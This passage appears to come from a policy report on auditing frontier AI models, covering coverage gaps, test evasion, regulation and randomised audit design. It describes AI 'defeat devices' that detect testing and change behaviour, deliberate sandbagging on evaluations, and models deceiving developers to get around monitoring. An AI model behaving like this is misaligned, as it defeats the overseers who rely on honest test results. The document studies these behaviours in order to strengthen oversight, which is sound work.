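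Burnat and Davidson acknowledge limits to their model. The scores are not probabilities, so the gap does not measure how much harm auditors would miss. The simulated developers see the plan and respond to it perfectly, and nobody has observed whether real developers do. In the model, a developer can choose only how much mitigation to do and can't tamper with the statistics, so the model explains neglect better than concealment. But a developer willing to conceal has a similar incentive, because the chance that an untested capability comes to light may fall below the deterrence threshold.

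### Evidence from pollution, taxes and cars

Researchers in other industries have measured what people do when they know what inspectors won't check. Many American monitoring sites measure airborne particles only one day in six, which costs about half as much as measuring every day, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the schedule in advance. Counties that exceed the limits face stricter rules for their factories and can lose federal approval for highway projects, so local governments have good reason to care which days are measured.

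*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements of the air around 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The difference was more than 7% when a county's particle pollution had been above the annual limit in the previous month, and almost zero when the air had recently been clean.

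Few things other than the monitoring calendar repeat every six days, so the pattern is hard to explain any other way. Zou also found no difference around sites that monitor every day, or around sites that follow the same calendar but measure pollutants without a legal limit. At 490 sites where monitoring ended, the difference disappeared afterwards. Some of the response probably came from local governments, which were 10% more likely to issue public air-quality warnings on monitored days. These warnings ask residents to drive less and save energy. The increase amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he examined, so warnings can't explain the whole response.

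When a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days it used to measure and barely changed on the others. Cities seem to have reduced pollution on monitored days without shifting it to unmonitored ones. If AI developers behave in the same way, testing for hacking won't make a model more or less manipulative.

Taxpayers also respond to what the authorities can see. In Denmark, employers and banks report most income directly to the tax authority, so anyone who understates a salary contradicts a record the authority already has. For other income, such as much of what self-employed people earn, the authority relies on what the taxpayer reports. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, analysed an experiment in which the authority thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. Evasion was close to zero on income that third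 parties had reported, but substantial on income that people reported themselves.

The following year, the authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people from both halves. The letters led people to declare more self-reported income, and the effect was larger when the stated chance of an audit was higher. People who had already been audited also declared more the next year. Kleven and colleagues ask in their title whether taxpayers are unwilling or unable to cheat, and the contrast between the two kinds of income suggests that many are unable.

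An AI developer's claims are more like self-reported income than a salary. Anyone can run a public benchmark on a released model, so a false score is risky, but results from private tests mostly reach outsiders through the company's own reports. The Danish results show that cheating was concentrated where records were missing. That is a good reason to worry about coverage gaps, but it doesn't prove that better salary records pushed cheating into self-employment. Olken's study of road projects in Indonesia comes closer to showing such a shift, since officials who expected an audit of the accounts were more likely to have relatives on the payroll.

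Volkswagen exploited a gap in test conditions. Regulators measured its cars' emissions in a laboratory, with the wheels turning on rollers. Software in some diesel cars recognised the pattern of a laboratory test and changed the engine's settings, so the cars passed but polluted far more on the road. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) recounts how researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. The EPA then issued a notice of violation in 2015. More tests in the same laboratory would have made little difference, because the software would have recognised those too.

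Emissions law calls such a component a defeat device. Ferrara uses the term for any AI system that detects some sign that it is being tested, changes its behaviour without anyone disclosing the change, and gets a better result in the test than in ordinary use. His clearest example from a developer is from April 2025, when Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama-4 Maverick model to LMArena, a public ranking in which people compare the answers of two models. That version briefly ranked second, but Meta released a different one to the public. LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy hadn't matched what it expected of developers, and it changed the policy.

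Meta's submission made a model look better than the released product, whereas a developer hiding a dangerous capability would want its model to look worse. Both would use the same method of giving examiners one version and customers another. Ferrara classifies only 11 of the 30 AI cases he collected as the deliberate work of people. He thinks the other 19 arose from training, although researchers dispute how to interpret some of the experiments behind that claim. His collection is therefore better evidence that behaviour can change under testing than that developers often arrange it.

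After the scandal, emissions regulators began to compare laboratory results with results from the road. AI auditors can similarly run the same tests on the version they receive and the version customers use. Ferrara also proposes varying one possible cue at a time, such as the format of a question or the apparent identity of the user, to see whether the model's behaviour changes. He reports no trial of this proposal. The method would miss a model that responds to a cue nobody thought to vary.

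### When rules for one company let another do less

Risk can also move between companies. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse a mathematical model with a developer that makes a general-purpose AI model and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The developer first brings the product up to some level of safety, and the specialist can then add more. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two firms share. Each firm's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds, so each additional unit of safety costs more than the last.

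If the firms split the revenue equally and no rules apply, each adds 0.25 units of safety and the product reaches 0.50. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49, slightly below its current level. The developer can then stop its safety work entirely, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 by itself or leave the market, and it can do so at a tiny profit. The rule therefore lowers the product's safety from 0.50 to 0.49 and raises the developer's profit from 0.1875 to 0.245, since the developer loses a little revenue but saves the whole cost of its safety work.

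The fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but a lower requirement can reduce safety more. With the same formulas and an equal revenue split, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety, and a requirement of 0.38 reduces it by almost a quarter. In Laufer and colleagues' own version of the example, the firms also bargain over how to divide the revenue, and safety again ends at 0.49. The developer keeps up most of its safety work but takes about 88% of the revenue, which leaves the specialist with no profit.

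Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this shape, some weak requirement on the specialist will backfire whenever both firms get a share of the revenue. A requirement at or above the safety level that the firms would have reached voluntarily can't backfire. Requirements on both firms can help everyone. For example, if the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Each firm would have liked to do more safety work if it could rely on the other to do its part, and the rules provide that assurance.

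An audit could cause the same problem if it held the firms that sell medical chatbots to an easy standard but did not cover the company whose model they use. The California and New York laws described earlier are less worrying in this respect because they bind large developers. In one of the paper's examples, which has three specialists, a requirement on the developer alone made all three products slightly safer.

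The model assumes that firms always comply or leave the market, so it doesn't account for concealment. It also has only one developer, so it can't show whether customers would move from an audited developer to a less careful rival, which might be a larger problem in practice. And it treats safety as a single quantity, so a specialist can make up for anything the developer leaves undone. A hospital software firm probably couldn't do that if the underlying AI model was good at designing pathogens and criminals could use it without going through the firm's product.

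### When testing one capability makes others safer

Testing one capability can also make the others safer. Holmström and Milgrom's result depends on tasks competing for effort, and it can reverse if work on one task makes another easier. Much safety work has this effect. Protecting a model's weights from thieves protects the public from everything thieves could do with the model, including things nobody has tested. Banning suspicious customers and keeping good records of how people use a model also help with more than one danger.

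Burnat and Davidson give each harm its own mitigation, so their model leaves out mitigations that reduce more than one harm, but these are easy to add. Under the uneven plan, the developer puts 0.375 units of effort into biology. Suppose half of that effort also works against a harm that the auditor doesn't test. That harm then falls from 1 to about 0.83, slightly below the 0.838 it would have reached under the original even plan. If the developer instead spends the same effort on a filter that blocks questions about viruses, the harm from manipulation stays at 1.

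Laufer and colleagues found something similar when the firms in their model could work on both safety and performance. If work on one made the other cheaper, and rules applied to both firms, both exceeded the required level of safety. If work on one made the other much more expensive, the firms tended to specialise, one in safety and the other in performance.

Testing one capability can also help if the result is evidence about another, as OpenAI assumes when it uses biology tests in place of chemistry tests. Auditors could check whether skills in the two fields rise together by running the chemistry benchmark DualChem and SecureBio's virology test on the same series of models.

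Even a strong correlation between two capabilities would be less useful against a developer that wants to hide something. The two may rise together in models that aren't underperforming on purpose, but a developer that knows which one auditors use as an indicator can suppress it and leave the other alone. The British sandbagging contest showed that this is possible, since models deliberately underperformed on some tests but not on others. Auditors who are worried about concealment therefore need to test both capabilities, although testing one can be enough when they are worried only about honest oversights.

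Some indirect evidence from China suggests that better measurement can reduce a problem overall. *Informed Enforcement*, a study in the *American Economic Journal*, examines what happened when the government introduced real-time air pollution monitors. Local officials took more enforcement action against firms and targeted it better, and aggregate pollution fell, so the monitors did more than push pollution to places without them. But the study concerns air pollution rather than a list of separate dangers, so it is only a rough guide to whether testing a model's biology capabilities would make it safer in other respects.

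The readings seem to have helped in China because officials used them to go after the firms responsible. An AI regulator could similarly respond to a worrying biology result by investigating the rest of the model and requiring better security for all of it. If the developer can satisfy the regulator with a filter for virology questions, the benefit will probably be limited to virology.

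## Why an untested capability escapes the rules

Most rules on dangerous capabilities take effect in five steps. A law or company policy names a danger, somebody tests for the capability behind it, the test produces a finding, the developer compares that finding with a capability threshold, and the developer must act if the finding crosses it, for example by adding safeguards or delaying the release. OpenAI went through all five steps for biology in GPT-6 Astra, as described earlier, and ended with a High rating, which calls for extra safeguards.

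A duty that begins when a model's test score reaches a threshold never takes effect if nobody runs the test. A developer that has never measured how well its model manipulates people, for example, has no score to compare with the threshold. The developer may have broken no rule, and the model may be harmless, but a dangerous model would escape the duty in the same way.

### What each set of rules names

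The European Union's rules go furthest beyond a fixed list. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, roughly meaning large-scale harms specific to the most capable models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign it must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, hacking and harmful manipulation. They are also expected to identify others, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

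To find those others, a developer must list possible risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society, using what it knows about similar models and past incidents. It then decides which are systemic. It must run tests for each risk it identifies, including open-ended tests in which testers look for behaviour nobody predicted.

This is a duty to look further, but the developer decides what it has found. A risk counts only if it is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The open-ended testing is also part of analysing a risk the developer has already identified. Testers exploring biological weapons might well come across the genomic ability that Barnett and Thiergart imagined, but a danger unrelated to any risk on the developer's list could go unnoticed.

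In a statement published with the Code, the independent experts who led the drafting also warned that nobody at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development. They asked for a dedicated unit to do this and for regular reviews of the Code, for example every two years.

California's SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" using a closed list of model behaviors. In the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack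 or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

The wording leaves out manipulation, unless it is part of one of the listed acts, and harm that builds up over thousands of small incidents. Because the hacking clause requires an absence of meaningful human oversight, it apparently wouldn't cover a model that helped a human hacker at every step of an attack, however much damage the attack did.

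Even for the listed dangers, SB 53 leaves the testing largely to the developer. A large developer must publish a framework describing its approach to setting thresholds and assessing models against them. When it releases a model, it must summarise the assessments it conducted under that framework and the results, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A developer whose framework contains only a limited chemistry test therefore has little to report about chemistry. It must still follow the framework it publishes, so the law binds it more than a voluntary promise would.

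A California Assembly analysis calls this a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that an earlier version would have required developers to describe their testing procedures in specific detail and, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year. Legislators dropped both requirements. But the auditor would have checked only whether the developer had followed its own protocol, so the audit would probably not have covered any capability the protocol left out.

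California's Department of Technology must consider every year whether three of the law's definitions are out of date. All three concern which models and companies the law covers. The review doesn't include the definition of catastrophic risk, so it won't add a danger to that definition's list.

New York's RAISE Act also relies on frameworks that developers write themselves. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and vague about auditing. Companies' own policies often determine what happens to a model before any regulator sees it, so the table compares the lists in the European and Californian rules with those in three company policies as they stood in 2025.

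| Rules | Dangers with a required assessment or threshold | Search for other dangers |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation | Required, but the developer decides what qualifies |
| California's SB 53 | Help with weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, evading control | Not required |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Research on some others, without thresholds |
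| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation, automated AI research | At the company's discretion |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, automated AI research | Hacking watched, without a formal threshold |

### How a capability leaves a list or joins one

A company can change its own list of tracked capabilities without asking anyone. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list and said it would address it through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

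The same revision made nuclear and radiological threats and self-replication "research categories", which OpenAI studies but sets no thresholds for. Persuasion, nuclear and radiological weapons, and self-replication are also the only capabilities in the earlier Astra table for which no reported test was found. This is what one would expect if the list determines what OpenAI tests, but it doesn't prove that the revision caused the gaps, since OpenAI might have tested for these capabilities privately.

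Under the revised framework, no persuasion score, however high, would by itself hold up a release. There is a decent argument for removing persuasion. It tends to do harm through wide use over a long time, so a company can watch for abuse and respond, whereas a weapon may do all its damage at once. A score from before the release might also poorly predict what happens in an election. But rules about use take effect only after people have the product.

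OpenAI also set criteria for tracking a danger, one of which is that the danger must be measurable. This is sensible up to a point, because nobody can apply a threshold without a measurement. But it keeps a danger with no good test off the list, which gives the company less reason to pay for a test that could put it there.

By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. A model that was very good at this could therefore trigger safeguards at Google DeepMind but none at OpenAI, although the danger to the public would be the same.

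The EU's Code narrows the difference. OpenAI has signed it, so it has to assess harmful manipulation under the Code regardless of what its own policy tracks. The full results go to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary. This is one reason a capability missing from a published system card may still have been tested.

### Models used only inside the company

Many duties begin when a developer releases a model, but by then the company may have been using it for months. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined how the EU rules, the California and New York laws and a proposed federal law treat models used only inside the company. They point out that such models often have fewer safeguards and more power than public ones. Staff may use a version that never refuses a request, and that version may be able to change the company's code, start training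 runs or direct other AI systems.

On their reading, the EU rules probably cover this. A recital in the AI Act treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, even for the provider's own use. The exemption for scientific research is narrow and shouldn't cover speeding up commercial product development. But nobody has tested these boundaries yet.

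The Code also covers internal models less thoroughly in practice. It requires assessment throughout a model's life, but between full assessments a developer may use lighter tests that need not meet its standards of rigour. The detailed report on a model's capabilities is due only when the model goes on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a purely internal model, regulators would mainly see the company's high-level framework and reports of any serious incidents.

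The California and New York laws explicitly mention internal use, in nearly identical terms. Developers must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. They must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, though California lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule. The states don't receive the test data, and neither law gives them an independent way to check the summaries' accuracy.

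New York adds a register that large developers must renew every two years. Officials can use it to see which companies to watch, but not which models those companies are running. The proposed federal law, introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights. But its ban on deployment without compliance would apply only once a model was made available outside the developer, and officials can't demand the weights of a model they don't know exists.

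Kwon and Casper studied legal texts, so they can't show that any developer has used these gaps to avoid scrutiny. Their concern is still practical because outsiders are least likely to notice a missing test when a model is unreleased, and unreleased models raised METR's estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress.

### Models that change after the audit

A developer can also release the audited model and then alter it. The developer might train the model further, give it new tools, let it use more computing power on each answer, or loosen a filter. Any of these changes could create a capability that was absent during the test.

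Under the EU Code, a developer must update its assessment when such a change materially affects the model's capabilities. If the change is deliberate, the developer must complete the full assessment before customers get the new version. It must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for instance, nothing relevant has changed. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, and lets each developer describe how it decides when a modification is substantial.

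Kwon and Casper worry about changes that look minor individually. Suppose a developer treats any improvement below 5% as immaterial and makes twelve successive improvements of 4% each. The model is then 60% better, but no change has triggered a new assessment. A careful developer would compare the latest version with the one it last tested, but neither state law defines which changes between reporting periods require a new disclosure.

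*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine developers disclose about changes to models that customers use over the internet. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the safety report.

Much of the trouble is with names. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 described "gpt-5-thinking", but its service offered dated versions, and the card didn't specify which of them OpenAI had evaluated. Only Anthropic named a fixed, publicly available version as the one it had tested. Even there, some of its figures for dangerous capabilities were the highest scores from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. (For judging danger that is good practice,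 but it makes the scores harder to match to the product.)

Six of the nine also had terms of service that restrict, or could plausibly restrict, benchmarking. Better identification seems feasible, since Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a fingerprint computed from its contents.

The study relied on public information, and one person did all the scoring, although a co-author checked the evidence afterwards. Abraham and Bucknall show how hard it would be for an outsider to tell whether a developer had made a dangerous change, but they don't show that any developer did.

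Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing the word "material" with measurable triggers. A large enough shift on a set of capability tests would require a full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in the model's answers would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter or a tool would require a dated disclosure. This is a clear improvement because developers would no longer judge their own changes. But the re-evaluation trigger would work best for capabilities the tests already cover. If a model got much better at something nobody measures, the developer would at most have to update its documentation. Abraham and Bucknall also concede that developers might learn to do well on the reference tests while the model changes in other ways.

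### Why a developer might prefer not to know

The missing tests described so far could all be oversights, but a developer may also avoid a test on purpose, and a rule that makes it publish the result can make avoidance more tempting. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), by the economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite, shows this with a mathematical model of a seller that can test its product before selling it. Buyers in the model can't see whether the seller has tested.

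Suppose, using invented figures, that a seller's product is equally likely to be good, and worth $100 to buyers, or bad, and worth $20. A test costs $5. If the law requires the seller to publish any result it has, buyers who see no result know that it didn't test, and they pay the average value of $60. If the seller tested, it would get $100 half the time and $20 the other half. That also averages $60, but the test would leave it $5 worse off, so it chooses not to find out whether the product is good.

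If disclosure is voluntary, buyers are suspicious of a silent seller, because a seller with a bad result would also stay silent. Buyers who assume the worst pay a silent seller only $20. A seller that tests, and publishes the result if it is good, earns $55 on average after paying for the test. The seller therefore tests, and buyers end up better informed than under the compulsory rule.

This does not mean that AI developers should be free to keep their results secret. The voluntary rule works in the model because buyers care about the quality being tested and pay less when they are suspicious. A firm that buys an AI model to answer customers' emails has little reason to pay less for it if nobody has checked whether it can help make a nerve agent. Most of the people in danger are not buyers, so developers face little market pressure to disclose their results.

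A bad result also costs an AI developer much more. In the earlier example, disclosing a dangerous capability costs $300 million. If the developer thinks there is a 40% chance that its model has the capability, an honest test has an expected cost of $120 million, plus the price of the test. If its duties begin only with a finding, skipping the test costs nothing unless something goes wrong later.

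SB 53 has some of this problem, because it requires developers to summarise the assessments they conduct but lets them decide, within their frameworks, which ones to conduct. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that said it had "seen no evidence" of a danger, after deliberately not looking for any, might be in breach, since a true statement can still mislead. It would have a defence if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

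A duty to test directly prevents a developer from choosing not to find out what its model can do. The EU Code imposes this duty for each of its four named risks and for any others the developer identifies. It also sets standards for test quality, which matter because a developer that would rather not know may test badly. Testers must put at least as much effort into elicitation as the relevant attackers could, and they should have appropriate access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests, while METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which wasn't an assessment under the Code, had ten.

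Developers must also bring in qualified independent evaluators. If they search properly and can't find any, they may go ahead, but they must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

A developer can also skip the independent evaluators for a particular risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one with regard to that risk. The new model must score no higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the developer must know of no other reason to expect more danger. The older model can have been on the market before the Code came out, as long as the developer understands it well and has no reasonable grounds to think it dangerous.

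A capability that nobody looked for in the old model could therefore go unexamined in the new one too. The exemption also gives a dishonest developer a reason to make a model do badly on the cheap tests, because a low score excuses it from the harder ones. This probably matters little for the most advanced models, since they score well above anything from early 2025. It matters more for smaller models, which the exemption is meant to help.

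### Treating a capability as present until tests rule it out

A rule could also start from the opposite assumption and treat a model as having a dangerous capability until the developer has shown otherwise. Anthropic did something close to this in May 2025. Its policy required stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic hadn't established that Claude Opus 4 could do this. It turned the safeguards on anyway, as a "precautionary and provisional" step, because it had decided that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", as Ho and Berg quote it. (ASL-3 was Anthropic's name for that level of danger and its safeguards.)

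OpenAI followed the same logic in August 2026 when it said it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It later rated the model Critical, so the precaution was not a false alarm.

Both companies had run tests and found the results worrying. A general rule would also have to cover capabilities that nobody has tested, by counting a missing test as a failure to rule the capability out.

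This would give developers a financial reason to test. With the same figures as before, a developer that skips the test now bears the $300 million cost of the safeguards for certain. If it tests, and the test reliably clears a harmless model, it bears that cost only 40% of the time, or $120 million on average. It would therefore pay up to $180 million for such a test, whereas under the ordinary rule it would have paid to avoid one.

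Real tests can't clear a harmless model so easily, because they give only a lower bound on a model's capability. If the test clears a harmless model only half the time, the average cost rises to $210 million, including $90 million from delaying harmless products. The delay also hurts customers who wanted the product, and a developer that applies the rule voluntarily may lose sales to one that doesn't.

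The *International AI Safety Report*, in a passage that a California Assembly analysis quotes, describes the general dilemma. Acting early on limited evidence may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared if capabilities improve suddenly. The right choice depends heavily on how bad the harm could be. If safeguards cost $300 million and the harm would cost $1 billion, the safeguards are worth having only if they lower the probability of harm by at least 30 percentage points. If the harm would cost $100 billion, a reduction of 0.3 percentage points is enough. The default therefore makes sense for a danger like a pandemic weapon, where the harm could be enormous and safeguards must be in place beforehand, but it is much harder to justify for a danger that is merely expensive.

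The default also can't apply to everything, because nobody can prove that a model lacks every capability anyone might imagine. Officials would still need to list the dangers that a developer has to rule out, so the default would help only with untested capabilities that someone has already thought of.

The default also gives a developer that would once have skipped the test a $300 million incentive to score low, and one way to score low is to weaken the test. If officials adopt the rule without good elicitation and independent testers, they might replace deliberate ignorance with sandbagging. That might still be progress, since whistleblowers are more likely to expose sandbagging.

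The EU Code contains a milder version of the same idea. When a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must add a safety margin to allow for tests that understated the model's ability and for improvements after the assessment. The developer chooses the margin's size but has to justify it to the AI Office, so a weak test should at least count for less than a strong one.

### What still applies without a test

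A developer that has tested nothing still has some legal duties. The AI Act's general duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies whether or not a company has signed the Code. Meta, which refused to sign, must meet that duty another way.

Negligence law may apply as well. People harmed by a product can generally sue if its maker failed to take reasonable care, and a court may decide that reasonable care included a test the maker never ran. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the judges thought that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A developer that skipped a cheap and well-known biology test might have trouble justifying that decision, even if its competitors had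 skipped the test too.

Lawsuits are a poor substitute for testing, though. They come after the harm, and the victims have to show that the missing test would have made a difference. If a criminal used the model, the developer can argue that the criminal was responsible. A bad test result could also become evidence in court that the company knew of the danger, which gives companies another reason not to test. Courts can also consider what a careful company should have known, which weakens that reason but doesn't remove it.

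Incident reporting rules also apply whether or not anyone had tested for the capability involved. Under the EU Code, a developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. New York allows 72 hours and California fifteen days, and both require faster reporting when lives are in immediate danger.

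California's categories are narrower, since all but one require actual harm. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody was reported hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face, so it would probably have counted only under this exception.

The EU Code makes more use of events that did no harm. Developers have to consider near misses when they list risks, and a near miss involving a similar model can be grounds for updating an assessment. A near miss at one company can therefore lead another company to add an untested capability to its list.

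## Choosing what to test and what to announce in advance

An auditor with a fixed budget gets no extra money for tests when a danger is added to its list, so it has to decide how to divide its tests among the listed dangers. It also has to decide how much to tell developers before the audit begins.

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares announcing what a test will cover to announcing where police are posted on a road. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the road is 100 miles long, speeding saves a driver $5 worth of time per mile, and the fine is $40. Ten patrol cars each watch one mile. Drivers who know where the cars are will slow down for those ten miles and speed through the other 90. Drivers who don't know face an average fine of $4 a mile, which is less than $5, so they speed everywhere. With twenty cars, the average fine rises to $8 a mile, so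 drivers who don't know where the cars are slow down along the whole road. Drivers who know slow down only for the twenty watched miles.

It is therefore better to announce the locations when police are few, and to keep them secret when police are plentiful or the fine is high. Lazear was mainly writing about school exams. He concluded that teachers should tell students who find learning hard exactly what the exam will cover, because they will at least learn that much, and give more able students a vaguer standard.

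### Four tests for ten capabilities

Suppose auditors are worried about ten capabilities but can test for only four. Each test has a 60% chance of revealing a capability that a developer is hiding. The developer's model has all ten, and hiding any one of them is worth $300 million. For each one discovered, the developer loses that gain and pays a separate sanction of $900 million, so the deterrence threshold is 25%, as calculated earlier. For now, assume that hidden capabilities can be discovered only through the audit.

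If the auditors announce a fixed list of four capabilities to test, the chance of exposure is 60% for those four and zero for the other six. The developer admits to the four and hides the six, for a safe profit of $1.8 billion.

If the auditors instead draw four capabilities at random from all ten, each has a 40% chance of being tested, and the chance of exposure is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. That is just under the threshold, so the developer hides all ten, even though it earns an average of only $12 million on each.

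The auditors can do much better by announcing that they will leave out one capability and draw four from the other nine. Each of those nine then has a 4/9 × 0.6, or 26.7%, chance of exposure, which is enough to deter the developer from hiding any of them. The developer hides the tenth. Deterrence works here only because the developer knows which capability the auditors have left out. If they dropped one at random without saying which, the chance of exposure for every capability would return to 24%.

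| Plan | Chance of exposure | Capabilities the developer hides | Average profit from hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced list of four | 60% for four, 0 for six | 6 | $1.8 billion |
| Four at random from all ten | 24% | 10 | $120 million |
| Four at random from an announced nine | 26.7% for nine, 0 for one | 1 | $300 million |
| Five at random from all ten | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Four at random from all ten, with 10% outside detection | 31.6% | 0 | 0 |

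With *m* tests and a pool of *n* capabilities, the chance of exposure is *md*/*n*. This must exceed *p*\*, so the pool must be smaller than *md*/*p*\*, which here is 2.4/0.25, or 9.6. If the sanction were only $600 million, the threshold would be 33% and the pool could contain at most seven capabilities. At a threshold of 50%, it could contain at most four, the same as the fixed list. Lazear's advice to announce or keep quiet therefore covers the two extremes, and an auditor can often do best somewhere in between.

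A little more effort on elicitation could take the place of a fifth test, since raising the sensitivity from 60% to 63% would bring the draw from all ten up to 25.2%.

Detection outside the audit also helps. If each capability also has a 10% chance of coming to light without the audit, the draw from all ten gives a detection chance of 1 − 0.76 × 0.9, or 31.6%, and even three tests would be enough, at 26.2%. But employees and outside researchers are more likely to notice some capabilities than others, so if the auditors must leave one out, a good candidate is one that ordinary users would soon come across.

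Nobody knows *d* or *p*\* to within a percentage point, and a developer may misjudge the odds. A cautious auditor would therefore not rely on a margin of less than two points above 25%. It could draw from eight capabilities instead of nine, which gives 30% but leaves two untested.

### If one discovery costs the developer everything

In the example so far, the developer loses only the gain from the capability that the auditors find. But a regulator might order the whole model off the market after one discovery. Suppose that after any discovery, the developer forfeits the gains from everything it is hiding and pays a single $900 million sanction, however many capabilities are involved.

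Under the draw of four from ten, hiding one capability is still worth 0.76 × $300 million − 0.24 × $900 million, or $12 million. To hide two, the developer has to get both past the auditors. The draw misses both capabilities one time in three, includes exactly one of them 53.3% of the time, and includes both 13.3% of the time. A test misses with probability 0.4, so the chance that neither comes to light is

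0.333 + 0.533 × 0.4 + 0.133 × 0.4² = 0.568

Hiding two capabilities is worth 0.568 × $600 million − 0.432 × $900 million, an expected loss of $48 million. The second capability adds $300 million to the potential gain but raises the chance of losing $900 million from 24% to 43%. Hiding three would bring an expected loss of about $150 million. The developer therefore hides one capability and admits to the other nine.

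This reverses the ranking of two of the plans. When sanctions were separate, the announced pool of nine was far better than the draw from all ten. Now the developer hides one capability under either plan, but it faces a 24% chance of exposure under the draw from all ten and no risk under the pool of nine, where it hides the excluded capability. Auditors should therefore find out how regulators will treat a first discovery before deciding whether to exclude any capability. The announced list of four is still the worst plan, because the developer hides six capabilities at no risk.

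### Announcing the odds

Game theorists call this kind of contest an inspection game. An inspector with limited resources decides whether and where to check, and the other side decides whether and where to cheat. If the inspector's choice is predictable, the other side cheats elsewhere. But if the other side never cheats, checking wastes the inspector's resources, and once the inspector stops, the other side gains by cheating again. So neither side can settle on a fixed choice, and both end up choosing at random.

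Suppose a test for one capability costs $5 million and detects the capability 60% of the time when a developer is hiding it, and that finding it is worth $100 million to the public. The test is then worth running only if there is more than an 8.3% chance that the developer is hiding the capability. If neither side can commit in advance, in equilibrium the developer hides the capability about 8% of the time and the auditor tests about 42% of the time, because at those rates neither can gain by changing.

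Now suppose the auditor can bind itself to test 42% of the time and announces this. The chance of exposure is then 25.2%, and the developer stops hiding anything, even though the auditor runs practically the same number of tests as before. Lin and colleagues found a similar benefit from announcing the intensity of checks in their model of data deletion. The auditor will find it hard to keep its word, because somebody will propose cutting the budget after several years of clean results. A law or contract that fixed the number of tests would help.

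Auditors should therefore announce the pool, the number of tests and the rules of the draw, but not its outcome. A developer that learns early which four capabilities will be tested has the same incentives as it would under a fixed list of four. The developer also has to believe that the draw is random, so the auditors could hold it in front of a witness.

An auditor that can't run enough tests every time might do better to concentrate them. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that police who want to minimise crime can sometimes do best with intermittent periods of especially heavy surveillance, chosen at random. In the example with separate sanctions, the auditors could run five tests in four audits out of five and none in the other, for an average of four tests per audit. They would choose the skipped audit at random and announce it beforehand.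 The developer would then hide nothing in the four audits with tests and everything in the skipped one. Unlike a driver who speeds on a day without a crackdown, it would still be taking a risk, because a capability it hides this time may still be in the model at the next audit. Skipping an audit seems a poor idea for a danger that could cause a catastrophe before the next one.

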